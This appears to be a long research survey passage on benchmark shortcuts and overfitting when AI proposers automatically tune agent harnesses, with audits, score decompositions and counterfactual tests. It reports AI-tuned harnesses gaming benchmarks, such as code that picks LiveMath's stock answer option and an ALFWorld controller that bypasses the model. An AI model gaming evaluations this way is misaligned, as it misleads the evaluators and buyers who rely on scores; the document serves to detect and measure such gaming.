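Tang and colleagues use 6,975 distractors for 279 tasks, an average of exactly 25 each. They pool the documents from all tasks, so an agent can't easily exploit that number. But if a benchmark gave each task its own folder and a fixed number of distractors, a harness could be built to discard that many files. Tang and colleagues also designed the supporting documents so that each neighbouring pair shares a piece of evidence. Unless the distractors overlap in the same way, a system could find the supporting documents by looking for documents that partly repeat one another.

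Length can also give distractors away. DRFLOW's prompts, for example, allow longer paragraphs for evidence than for distractors. None of this shows that any system has used these patterns, which are hypotheses the builders could test.

### A worked case: one generated company and eight templates

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built by the company Eon in enough detail to audit its construction from the paper alone. The benchmark is set in a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. Ordinary code writes everything, without a language model. Eight templates each produce one question about the company. The builders require the obvious answer to each question to be wrong, so an agent that reads only the record named in the question will fail.

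One question asks what service credit the customer Dovewood Analytics is owed. The contract record shows 0%, but at the end of one recorded call a salesperson promises five percentage points off for every month of the contract in which the customer opened an urgent ticket. The discount is capped at 15 points and starts from the first such month. Dovewood opened urgent tickets in four months, the first in December 2023, and its contract ended in September 2024. The right answer is therefore 15% for ten months from December 2023. To work this out properly, an agent has to combine the contract, the call and the tickets.

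This is difficult for agents that haven't seen the benchmark before. Gruenbaum and colleagues ran six models in two harnesses, three times each, and the models answered this question correctly in 10 of 36 runs. The best combination of model and harness, which used Claude Fable 5.1, answered correctly in 18 of 24 runs across all eight questions. Two questions require choosing among similar records, such as several renewal offers, and the models answered these correctly in one of 72 runs.

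A team that tuned on this benchmark could find much easier ways to get the service-credit answer. The salesperson's promise is the same sentence in every generated company, and it always comes at the end of a call, unconnected with the conversation before it. A search for a few of its words would find it immediately. Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to recognise the promise.

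The numbers are also predictable. The template considers only customers with urgent tickets in at least two months, so the credit can only be 10% or 15%. When Gruenbaum and colleagues generated a second company from a different random seed, the template chose a different customer, but the credit was again 15% from December 2023. Only the number of months changed, to 13, because the new customer's contract ended three months later. A harness with "15%, December 2023" written into its instructions could answer both questions correctly from the contract's end date alone, without opening any calls or tickets.

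Another template asks why a customer dropped a planned purchase and offers five possible causes, including pricing and competitors. The true cause is always an outage, so the correct answer is always "incident". The question also asks for a ticket, which is always the customer's last urgent one before the deal closed.

The wording of the questions may also be a clue. Four of the eight use the word "actually"; one, for example, asks what credit a customer is "actually owed". The benchmark also has 27 questions whose rules are written down, and for those the records are usually reliable. If "actually" rarely appears in those 27, a harness tuned on the benchmark could end up treating the obvious record as unreliable only when the question contains that word.

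The agents' low scores suggest that they didn't use these shortcuts. But the rule "the obvious record is wrong" would be harmful to learn, because at most companies the contract record is usually right. The benchmark also rewards some habits that would be useful elsewhere. In one question, the agent has to notice that people stopped updating one of two engineering projects, and checking which project is still active would help at any firm.

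Two generated companies are too few to show how often these coincidences occur. Since the generator runs on code alone, the builders could produce several hundred companies and count how often each answer comes up. If "15%, December 2023" were right for most of them, the template would need more variety.

### An audit in four steps

Researchers have long tested benchmarks by hiding part of the input. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that three teams in 2018 trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The classifiers beat chance, even though the correct answer depends on the premise. On SNLI, a widely used collection, Gururangan and colleagues reached about 67%, compared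 with about a third for guessing. The people who wrote the hypotheses had habits that hinted at the answer, such as using negative words for contradictions.

HotpotQA, a set of questions meant to require facts from two paragraphs, had a similar problem with its distractors. Each question came with the two needed paragraphs and eight distractors on similar topics. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine facts from different paragraphs. It scored 67 F1, comparable to the best systems of the time. Often only one paragraph contained an answer of the right type, so a model could find the answer without connecting the two needed paragraphs.

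An auditor of a workflow benchmark should first remove the question and ask a system which files are the evidence. The system should do little better than chance. The auditor should then restore the question, remove the evidence and check whether the system still answers correctly. Mavali and colleagues did something similar when they shortened each user's request until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer solve the task without the cue. They excluded six tasks that it could still solve. If a task supposedly needs several records, the auditor should also supply them one at a time, as the HotpotQA study did. Dovewood's service credit might fail that check, because a tuned system needs only the contract.

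A model can also answer correctly without the evidence by relying on memory. This is unlikely if the company is invented, but the model may know a public codebase or a standard software product well enough to answer.

The second step is to train a classifier on surface features, because an untuned system may miss patterns it would learn from tuning. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, did this with tests that ask about images and videos. They divided each test into five parts, trained a text-only model on four, and scored it on the fifth, rotating until every question had a score. Before this training, the model scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, both close to chance. Afterwards, it scored 29.5 on MMStar and 39.1 on VSI-Bench, so VSI-Bench's text contained far more patterns that a model could learn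 to exploit.

Comparing the model's scores before and after training also helps to separate patterns from knowledge. On MMMU, a test of university subjects, training lowered the text-only model's score by 0.7 points, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. GPT-4o probably relied on what it already knew.

For company files, a simple classifier such as a random forest, which averages many small decision trees, could be trained to predict whether a file is evidence or a distractor from its length, file number, date, format, folder and share of rare words. It trains in seconds on an ordinary computer and shows which features contributed most to its predictions. The features should exclude the meaning of the text, because a competent system is supposed to recognise evidence by its content. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) applies a similar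 method to a collection of fake news, using only the articles' metadata.

All files from one task should stay in the same part of the split. The auditor should also train the classifier on two organisations and test it on the third. If the classifier still recognises the evidence, the benchmark's builders probably introduced the pattern. If it works at only one firm, the pattern may just reflect how that firm keeps its records.

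The third step is to compare simple rules for choosing a file with choosing one at random. Suppose each of 180 insurance tasks comes with ten files, one of which holds the evidence. Picking a file at random would find it in about 18 tasks. If the rule "open the longest file" finds it in 36, random picking would do that well in fewer than one in 10,000 audits. The result remains convincing even if the auditor tried 20 rules before finding this one.

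The chance baseline has to be the best score a system could get by guessing sensibly. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, another of the tests, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them. Brown and colleagues therefore compare their random forest's 43.0% on VSI-Bench with the 34.0% a system would score by always giving the most common answer. For the question about the dropped purchase, random guessing among five causes would be right 20% of the time, but always answering "incident" would be right every time.

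Finally, someone should read a sample of tasks together with the systems' logs, preferably someone who didn't write the tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) suggests recording three things about each run: what shortcut the protocol made available, whether the agent used it, and whether the score still supports the claim based on it. Recording these separately stops an auditor from treating every available shortcut as proof of cheating.

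Deleting every task that the audit flags can leave some kinds of task underrepresented. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. This lowered a fine-tuned model's score without video from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video from 57.1 to 48.7. But the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. A workflow benchmark could lose most of its complaints or fraud cases in the same way, and its scores would then support only a narrower claim.

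### The GooseReason audit

An audit of this kind shows that a pattern exists, but not that a system will use it. Xin (2026) tested for both the pattern and its use in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, using GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training models in mathematics, code and science. For each question, the dataset's makers hid a passage from a real document and asked a language model to write plausible but wrong replacements, so the right option is always real text and the distractors are always generated.

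In the first stage, Xin trained a classifier on five surface features, including the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length, to tell real options from generated ones. Over 315,499 options, its AUROC was 0.562. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random real option higher than a random generated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

That signal is weak, but a system could still gain from it. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves, always choosing whichever of four options the classifier rates most likely to be real would be right about 31% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

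On code, the AUROC was 0.416, which is below chance. Xin read ten code questions and found that every distractor was the right answer with one small change, such as < in place of >. This explains why the classifier couldn't separate real options from generated ones, but not why it did worse than chance on so many options.

The data split may explain the rest. If the options from one question fell on both sides of the split, a classifier could memorise them. A right answer in the test set would then resemble only wrong options in the training set, because each question has just one right answer, and the classifier would tend to label it as generated. A simpler classifier, less able to memorise, scored 0.503, which fits this explanation. Keeping each question's options on the same side of the split would show whether it is correct.

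In the second stage, Xin trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the original questions and another on a version in which a language model had reworded every option, so that real text no longer marked the right one. For code, the rewording changed only variable names, comments and layout, because a full paraphrase might have repaired the planted error.

Both models then answered 900 new questions with every option reworded, and again with one wrong option back in its original form. The exploitation gap is

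gap = accuracy with all options reworded − accuracy with one original distractor restored.

Xin expected the model trained on the original questions to have the larger gap if that training had taught it to exploit the pattern. Its gap was 0.021 and the other model's was 0.027, so the experiment gave no evidence that it had learned to do so.

### Why a pattern may go unused

A model is less likely to rely on a weak pattern if it can answer from the content. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this with inference questions that a classifier could answer from part of the input. When the researchers edited the rest so that the right answer changed, models trained on the full input often changed their answers too, so they had learned to use the context despite strong shortcuts in their training data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness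 to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on such patterns, depending on the task and the data.

Strong patterns and more training can produce a different result from Xin's. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The model may still have used the video when it had one, but it could get most of the improvement from the text alone.

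Xin's experiment was also too small to rule out the shortcut in GooseReason. Training lasted 60 steps, covering at most 480 of the 3,000 training questions. On the reworded questions, both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so they had learned little. Each model had only one training run, and another random seed might have reversed the order of the two gaps. Even ignoring variation between seeds, the difference between the gaps has a 95% interval of about ±5 points if the accuracies are treated as independent. A system that relied on the surface features alone gained only about 6 points from the whole pattern.

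The restored distractor may not have been a good test either, because it was machine-written, like every wrong option in the original training data. A model that had learned to avoid machine-written text would not be especially likely to choose it. Using real text as a wrong option would test for this shortcut more directly.

A stronger version of the test would use a larger model, train it until it clearly beat chance, and repeat each condition with at least five seeds. It would also need a positive control, a third group of models trained on data with an obvious planted pattern, such as a particular word in every right answer. If the test failed to detect that these models used the planted word, its failure to detect a subtler shortcut in the other models would be little evidence that they used none.

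## Finding out how much of a tuned system's gain comes from shortcuts

An audit of the distractors can show that a benchmark contains a giveaway pattern, but not how much of a tuned system's score depends on it. To measure this, a team can switch off the suspected shortcuts, give the untuned system the same amount of computation, and see how much of the gain is left. This works best when the tuning changed only the harness, because people can read and edit its rules, and is much harder when training has changed the model itself.

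### The tuning loop

Many teams now automate their tuning. A model attempts a group of tasks, called the search set, in its current harness. A second model, the proposer, reads the scores and the traces (records of every step the first model took) and edits the harness. The first model then attempts the tasks again. After a fixed number of rounds, the team keeps the highest-scoring harness. Engineers who tune by hand follow much the same cycle, but more slowly.

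This loop can produce a shortcut without anyone intending it. Suppose the system failed twelve tasks in the insurance benchmark by opening the wrong file. The proposer could respond by adding an instruction to check which policy covers the claim, or one to open low-numbered files first. If the file-number instruction fixes more of the twelve failures, it stays, because the score is the only criterion for keeping an edit.

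Choosing the highest score also favours lucky versions. If 20 versions are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 3 points, the best score will on average be about 5.6 points too high.

A task-specific shortcut, such as a note in the harness that claim 1047 should be refused, works only on tasks already seen, so a test on held-out tasks will show that the gain was not real. A benchmark-wide shortcut, such as the rule about file numbers, also works on held-out tasks, and the team may take the higher score there as proof that the tuning succeeded.

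### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide a gain into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder. Their method needs four scores on the same tasks: the original harness, the original harness with as much computation as the tuned one uses, the tuned harness, and the tuned harness with its detected shortcuts switched off. The three parts are

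overfitting = (tuned) − (tuned, shortcuts off)

extra computation = (original, matched computation) − (original)

remainder = (tuned, shortcuts off) − (original, matched computation)

and they add up to the whole gain. In the insurance example, tuning raised the score from 55% to 80%. Suppose the original harness reaches 60% with matched computation, and the tuned one falls to 66% without its shortcuts. Overfitting then accounts for 14 of the 25 points, extra computation for 5 and the remainder for 6.

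To match the computation, an analysis agent compares how many model calls or tokens the two harnesses use. If the tuned harness makes ten times as many calls, the agent might run the original harness ten times on each task and take a majority vote. A person checks the measure of computation and the method for combining the answers.

The way repeated attempts are combined matters. On SWE-bench, for example, one comparison gave the original harness three attempts per task instead of two, to match a tuned harness that made 1.44 times as many calls. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. A company would need its own way to identify the successful attempt, so it might gain less from the extra computation than this comparison suggests.

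The agent searches the tuned harness's code, prompts and any logs for shortcuts, which are rules that exploit the benchmark. These range from direct ones, such as fixed answers, lookup tables or code that bypasses the model, to subtler ones, such as a threshold fitted to the benchmark's statistics. The agent disables each shortcut with the smallest edit it can and leaves everything else unchanged. A person then reviews the evidence and the edits.

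The overfitting figure is a lower bound because the agent can only remove shortcuts that it has found and can separate from useful code. Any other shortcuts stay in the harness and still raise its score, so the gain left after removal is an upper bound on the general improvement.

These bounds hold only if each removed rule was a shortcut and removing it broke nothing else. People may also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. For example, a rule that sends an agent to the fridge to cool something exploits one benchmark's design, but it would also work in most kitchens. The split also measures the benefit of extra computation only on the original harness, and the same computation might help the tuned harness more or less.

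### Results on four benchmarks

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 settings, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a tuning method. The three tuning methods were Meta-Harness, which rewrites the harness code; SkillOpt, which edits only a document of written advice; and AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), which can change prompts, tools, skills and memory. The gain on the search set was statistically significant in 21 settings. In those settings, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, leaving about 32% that neither explained. Overfitting and extra computation together explained more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21.

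The averages differ greatly between benchmarks. The table gives the mean share of the gain over the settings with significant gains, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Settings with significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text game | 6 of 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | Multiple-choice research mathematics | 7 of 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
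| CREATE | Giving many good and varied answers | 3 of 5 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 5 of 7 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 settings, so they dominate the overall average. If each benchmark had equal weight, the shares would be 44% for overfitting, 22% for extra computation and 34% for the remainder. A team can't assume that 54% of its own gain is overfitting, because the share depends heavily on which patterns a benchmark contains.

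On CREATE, one tuned harness made 20 model calls per question. For Claude Haiku 4.5, giving the original harness a similar amount of computation recovered 49% of the gain. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the original harness with matched computation did better than the tuned one. Gains from extra computation can carry over to new work, but the user pays for the extra calls on every task.

SWE-bench is the most favourable case for tuning. One harness tuned on it alerted the agent when a command had failed to change any file, which would be useful in any codebase. It also warned against patches that added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because the successful repairs in the search set were short. This warning accounted for 23% of the gain and could do harm at a company whose repairs are longer.

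Even on SWE-bench, a large remainder doesn't guarantee that a gain will transfer. For two models, the method assigned the whole gain to the remainder, yet their tuned harnesses did worse than the original on held-out repairs. Their gains on the search set were only four and six tasks out of 48. The significance test treats the winning version as if it had been picked in advance, but the loop selected it for its high score. Luck could therefore explain much of these two gains.

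### The stock answer in LiveMath

Of the 35 LiveMath search questions, 21 include an answer option with wording to the effect that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. The option with this wording is the right answer in all 21 questions.

All three tuning methods found this shortcut. Meta-Harness produced code that looks for the option's wording and selects it before calling the model. SkillOpt's advice made the option the default choice, and AHE added a prompt instruction about choosing it. Using a strong model didn't prevent this. Claude Opus 4.8 tuned its own harness through AHE and gained 48.6 points, all of which Ding and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

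The same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions, and it is always correct there too. With the harness that Meta-Harness had tuned for it, the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71, for an overall score of 60% (75 of 124). If the builders replaced this option with ordinary answers, the score would be about 31%, assuming the system did as well on those 53 questions as on the other 71. They might be easier or harder, and with only 71 questions the 31% has a 95% interval of about ±11 points.

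A system that picked the stock option whenever it appeared and got everything else wrong would still score 43% on the test. A workflow benchmark would have the same problem if "refer to a manager" were the right action in every task that offered it.

### The ALFWorld controller that never calls the model

In ALFWorld, an agent does chores by typing commands, such as heating an object in the microwave and putting it on a table. Meta-Harness expanded the harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B from 66 lines of code to 503, and the new harness completed every game in the search set without calling the model. Its code contains a table of 47 objects and their likely locations. It identifies the task by matching fixed phrases, then follows a preset series of steps.

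This controller also completed 93.3% of the 120 held-out games, although Ding and colleagues had made the test stricter than usual. The search set had three types of chore in kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms. Of the held-out games, 75 involved other types of chore and 20 took place in bedrooms.

Ding and colleagues suggest that the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, already knew this public benchmark from its training, so it could write rules for chores that weren't in the search set. Holding tasks out of the tuning doesn't help if the proposer has already learned how they work.

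The controller might be a good product for somebody who needs to play exactly this game, since it is fast and costs almost nothing to run. But its score is not evidence that the small model has become a better agent. The controller might stop working if the game described its chores in different words.

### What held-out and validation tasks catch

Ordinary held-out tasks still reveal a lot of overfitting. Outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of the 15 settings with significant gains, and less than half as large in 8. In 4 settings, the tuned harness did worse than the original.

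The team can also choose between versions using a validation set, a group of tasks whose traces the proposer never sees. Ding and colleagues tried this in the 16 Meta-Harness settings, and choosing by validation score improved the held-out result in 10 and worsened it in 6. Average held-out scores rose by 8.5 points on SWE-bench and by 8.0 on ALFWorld, where the validation games included chores missing from the search set. They rose by only 0.8 points on LiveMath, where the validation questions also contain the stock option, so a harness that exploits it does well on them too.

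Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. They tuned harnesses for three models with a version of AHE. The average test score was 63.2% both before and after tuning.

Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of severe overfitting, but the tuning may have found little that helped. When they tuned and scored on the same tasks, using the benchmark's own checks as feedback, the average single-attempt success rate rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. With so few validation and test tasks, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

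The comparison with repeated attempts is more informative. Without access to the benchmark's checks, the models averaged 68.2% with the original harness. When each model made five attempts and chose the one it rated highest, the average rose to 72.3%. Tuning the harness on a similar budget produced 67.4%. A team that reports a gain from tuning should therefore show that it couldn't have got the same gain from repeated attempts.

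Tuning helped much more in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, where players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it played. But it adapted to each game separately and was scored on that same game. The result shows that an agent can learn while playing a game, but it doesn't show that what it learns would help with a different one.

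In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) tested how well models improve a harness under controlled conditions. The optimising model can read traces from the development tasks, but it receives only an overall score for the validation tasks and nothing from the test tasks. In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score the optimiser had received. If the two sets were equally hard and selection had no effect, this should happen in about half of the runs, or 81.

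The test tasks may just have been harder, and Ursekar and colleagues say their data can't separate this from overfitting. Running the untuned starting harness on both sets would help tell the two apart.

The optimisers improved test scores, but mostly when the starting harness was poor. On Terminal-Bench, they closed on average 31% of the gap to a perfect score when starting from a stub that scored zero, 13% when starting from a simple working harness, and 2% when starting from OpenCode, an established one. Some of the improvement came from extra computation. In one run on questions about company documents, Claude Opus 5 raised the number of parallel attempts in stages from three to six.

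### Tool habits learned in training

Training can also teach a model a shortcut that can't be found by reading the harness. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at its tasks, and those that earn a reward become more likely. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 500 factual questions, which web search helps to answer, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it could run Python code.

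In one version of the training data, they added a label that looked like a web index number to every factual question. The label had no bearing on whether a search was necessary. When they added it to school arithmetic problems, the rate of search calls rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy hardly changed, at 84.4% without the label and 83.0% with it, so anyone looking only at the score would have missed the extra searches. A company would still pay for these needless searches and wait for them to finish.

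A label produced a strong habit only if its wording suggested the tool and the model had learned to use that tool well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed roughly flat. Labels suggesting programming did little to increase the use of Python on factual questions when they were attached to the mathematics problems. When Yang and colleagues attached them to the factual questions instead, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points.

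The model learned the shortcut even when the link between cue and tool was imperfect. When the cue was an instruction about the answer format instead of a label, needless searches on harder mathematics problems rose by 21.7 points if the link held in all training examples and by 11.7 points if it held in 80%. At 70%, there was no increase. The exact threshold is uncertain because each result comes from a single training run of one small model.

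Penalising tool calls that another model judged unnecessary almost eliminated them without lowering accuracy. But a workflow team has to suspect the problem before it adds the penalty. It can check by adding and removing a label while keeping the task the same, then counting tool calls as well as correct answers. For instance, if every refund task in the training data has a "Billing" header, the team could put that header on a change-of-address task and see whether the system opens the payment records.

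### When people do the tuning

Engineers can also fit a product to a benchmark by hand, without an automatic loop. *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) compares Microsoft's Finance Agent with general-purpose systems on 251 finance queries, such as how much a customer owes. The Finance Agent scored 0.80 overall, compared with 0.67 for GPT-5.5, 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.55 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

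Pauli and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, disclose that they developed the Finance Agent and the benchmark together. They added queries in response to evaluation results, including failures. They also used real model outputs to revise the scoring criteria, and removed criteria that were no longer informative because systems nearly always met them. Only the Finance Agent's developers learned from this process, so part of its lead comes from exposure to the benchmark. The published scores don't show how large that part is.

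Other choices also favoured the Finance Agent. On two of the three kinds of task, every system had 60 seconds to answer, the Finance Agent's own budget. GPT-5.5 trailed the Finance Agent on accuracy by 0.10 in the main test. In a separate comparison, where GPT-5.5 used more reasoning effort, imposing the time limits lowered its accuracy by 0.26.

The overall score also includes groundedness, which measures whether the sources a system retrieved support its statements. The test harness captured only some of the general-purpose systems' sources, so their groundedness scores aren't fully comparable. In simple averages of the published scores, leaving out groundedness narrows the Finance Agent's lead over GPT-5.5 from about 0.12 to 0.09.

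A team in this position could save an early version of its agent and compare it with the current one on new queries written by people who have seen neither version's output. If the current version leads by much less on the new queries than on the old ones, much of its apparent progress was specific to the benchmark. The team could also give a competitor's system the same access to the development tasks and the same engineering time. Without one of these comparisons, a buyer can't tell how much of the lead would remain in another finance department.

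### Tuning on several benchmarks at once

A rule that exploits one benchmark should be less useful if the harness also has to do well on four others. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) tests this with five benchmarks covering command-line work, software repairs, banking service, company documents and general assistance. The same model solved the tasks and edited the harness. It started with a 49-line harness and received 12 new tasks from each benchmark in each of five rounds.

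On held-out tasks, the average gain was 5.3 points for GLM-5.3, 5.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.9 for GLM-5.3-Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 points because of a bad repair, not a shortcut. Luna had added code that deleted old messages when a conversation grew too long, which sometimes removed the user's request. When tasks then ran long, it treated this as pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

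Xu also ran the tuned harness for GPT-5.6 Sol on five benchmarks not used in the tuning. Scores rose by an average of 12.5 points, mostly because of BrowseComp-Plus, a search test on which the score rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness passed on the full output of every command, so a single broad search could exceed the model's input limit and end the task. The tuned harness truncated long outputs, which is a real and general improvement, although most established harnesses probably do it already. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero.

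The experiment doesn't show that using several benchmarks made the difference, because Xu didn't tune a comparable harness on just one. Xu also limited how many lines each edit could add, after early runs without a limit had accumulated rules that held only for individual tasks. No test separates the effect of this limit from the effect of using several benchmarks.

Tuning on several datasets can also produce a new kind of shortcut, in which the system recognises the dataset and applies the rules that suit it. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a harness tuned jointly on three sets of classification tasks, in medicine, law and chemistry. The harness chose its prompt by counting the possible labels and measuring their average length. One prompt allowed several labels per answer, which suited the legal cases because a defendant may face more than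 one charge.

The same rule selected that prompt on Banking77, a set of customer requests that played no part in the tuning. But each Banking77 request has exactly one correct label, so an answer with two labels is wrong. Kim and colleagues also measured the share of tasks the system solved at least once in 64 attempts. On Banking77 and two other new datasets, this share was 6 to 11 percentage points lower with the tuned harness than with the original.

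A harness tuned on three insurers could fail in the same way if it recognised each insurer by the layout of its letters and applied that insurer's approval rules. It would do well on held-out tasks from all three but apply the wrong insurer's rules at a fourth. Adding insurers would make such a lookup harder to maintain, but three may well be too few to prevent it.

### Restricting which edits the tuning can make

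Another approach is to reject narrow edits before they enter the harness. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a "generalization gate", a set of instructions to the proposer. The instructions ban any mention of a particular task, test, function or file path from the code under repair. They also require the proposer to consider whether an edit would still help with an unseen software library.

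Zhang and colleagues tuned a harness for GPT-5.4 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 450. The held-out score rose from 51.6% to 60.4%, compared with 54.7% for a harness tuned with AHE. Without further tuning, the same harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's held-out score from 70.2% to 73.6%.

They added the parts of their method one at a time:

| Version | Score on the 50 tuning tasks | Score on the 450 held-out tasks |
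|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| Tuning with the gate | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Adding the agent's own reports of problems with the harness | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Also tuning code and written guidance separately, then merging them | 66.0% | 60.4% |

Even with the gate, the agent's reports raised the score on the tuning tasks by 4 points and lowered the held-out score by 2.6, so the gate evidently didn't stop all overfitting. It's also unclear how much the gate contributed, because no version used the same tuning loop without it. The harness tuned with AHE had no gate, but its tuning also differed in other ways.

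The 450 held-out tasks come from the same repositories and use the same protocol as the 50 tuning tasks, so they can expose task-specific shortcuts but not benchmark-wide ones. The gate can also miss benchmark-wide shortcuts. A proposer could follow every instruction in it and still add a warning against long patches, like the one Ding and colleagues found. Such a warning mentions no task, file or library, and it would help with an unfamiliar library as long as the benchmark's repairs there were also short.

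## Changing the distractors and document layout while keeping the task the same

A team has to change a benchmark to expose a shortcut that works on all of its tasks. The team keeps each question, its answer and its evidence, and changes only things the work doesn't depend on, such as file numbers or the order of search results. Researchers call the changed version a counterfactual benchmark. It can expose a rule that nobody has noticed, whereas Ding and colleagues have to find suspicious rules in the harness before they can switch them off.

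Testing on more held-out tasks from the same benchmark is a poor substitute for changing the distractors and layout. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of small Qwen models on either a benchmark's training questions or its test questions. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, training on the training questions raised a model's test score from 52.2% to 75.2%, while training on the test questions instead raised it to 75.6%. The test score doesn't show whether the model learned the subject or learned habits that suit both sets of questions.

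### Lost gain, and why the starting version needs a rerun

The test needs four scores, from the starting system and the tuned system on both versions of the benchmark:

gain = (tuned system's score) − (starting system's score)

lost gain = (gain on the original benchmark) − (gain on the counterfactual benchmark)

Suppose the insurance team's starting system scores 55% and its tuned system 80%. The team then renumbers and reorders all the files at random, and the scores fall to 50% and 63%. The tuned system drops 17 points, but the starting system also drops 5, so the new numbering and order probably make the tasks a little harder for any system. The gain from tuning shrinks from 25 points to 13, a loss of 12.

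If the team reran only the tuned system, it would attribute all 17 points to the shortcut. It could also underestimate the shortcut's effect. If a change made the tasks easier, the starting system might rise to 75% while the tuned one stayed at 80%. The tuned score would look stable even though most of the gain over the starting system had disappeared.

Changes to the distractors and layout must not change the task. MaxxBench, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reproduces, slightly alters a programming task's requirements or starting code. This is a good way to look for memorised tasks, but the new task may also be harder, so a lower score could reflect the added difficulty rather than memorisation of the original.

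### How CHASE searches for damaging changes

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, built this test into the tuning process. In their method, CHASE (Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution), the proposer edits the harness as usual, and a second AI agent, the challenger, edits the protocol. One of their benchmarks is OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions about US Treasury bulletins that the software company Databricks describes in *OfficeQA Pro* (2026). On OfficeQA, the method works like this:

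1. The proposer reads the scores and traces from 49 questions and writes three new versions of the harness.
2. CHASE selects the version with the best original score, as long as it loses no more than 5 points of gain under any counterfactual found so far. The previous harness and the starting harness are also candidates, so CHASE can always fall back on the starting one.
3. The challenger studies the selected harness and the starting harness on another 49 questions. It suggests eight protocol changes that might destroy the gain.
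4. A program rejects invalid changes and repeats. CHASE runs both harnesses under two of the remaining changes and keeps the more damaging one.
5. CHASE tests that change on 24 fresh questions, with five runs of each. If the lost gain is at least 7.5 points, the change enters a permanent archive, and later harnesses have to withstand it.
6. After three rounds, CHASE picks a final harness by the rule in step 2 and freezes it. The researchers then test it once on 76 sealed questions.

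The program in step 4 runs seven checks. A valid change preserves the question and answer, the contents of the documents, the tools and their limits, and the scoring. It alters only what the challenger declared, applies one rule to all tasks without using their answers, and gives the same result every time. In the first round on OfficeQA, the program rejected a proposal to shuffle the search results because the code left them in their original order.

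The fresh questions in step 5 matter because the challenger searches for large losses and will sometimes find one by luck. Zhu and colleagues also ran CHASE on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. Moving a table's context below the table seemed to remove 6.67 points of gain, but it removed none on fresh questions.

All this takes a lot of computation. Tuning on OfficeQA used 689 million tokens with CHASE and 283 million with Harness Compass, which has a fixed ban on narrow edits. Testing an existing system on an archived change takes much less computation because it needs only one more pass through the tasks.

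### What the theorems guarantee

Zhu and colleagues prove three theorems about their method. The first limits how much of a gain can be lost on an ideal benchmark with no shortcuts left in it, provided that some sequence of archived changes would turn the original benchmark into the ideal one. The loss is at most the number of changes in that sequence multiplied by the largest loss measured in the archive, plus allowances for sampling error and for changes that do more damage together than separately.

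The other two theorems deal with when to stop. If harnesses' responses to protocol changes can differ in only a limited number of ways, the challenger will eventually run out of changes that pass confirmation. When a round ends without a confirmed change, no valid change can destroy much of the current harness's gain, again allowing for sampling error.

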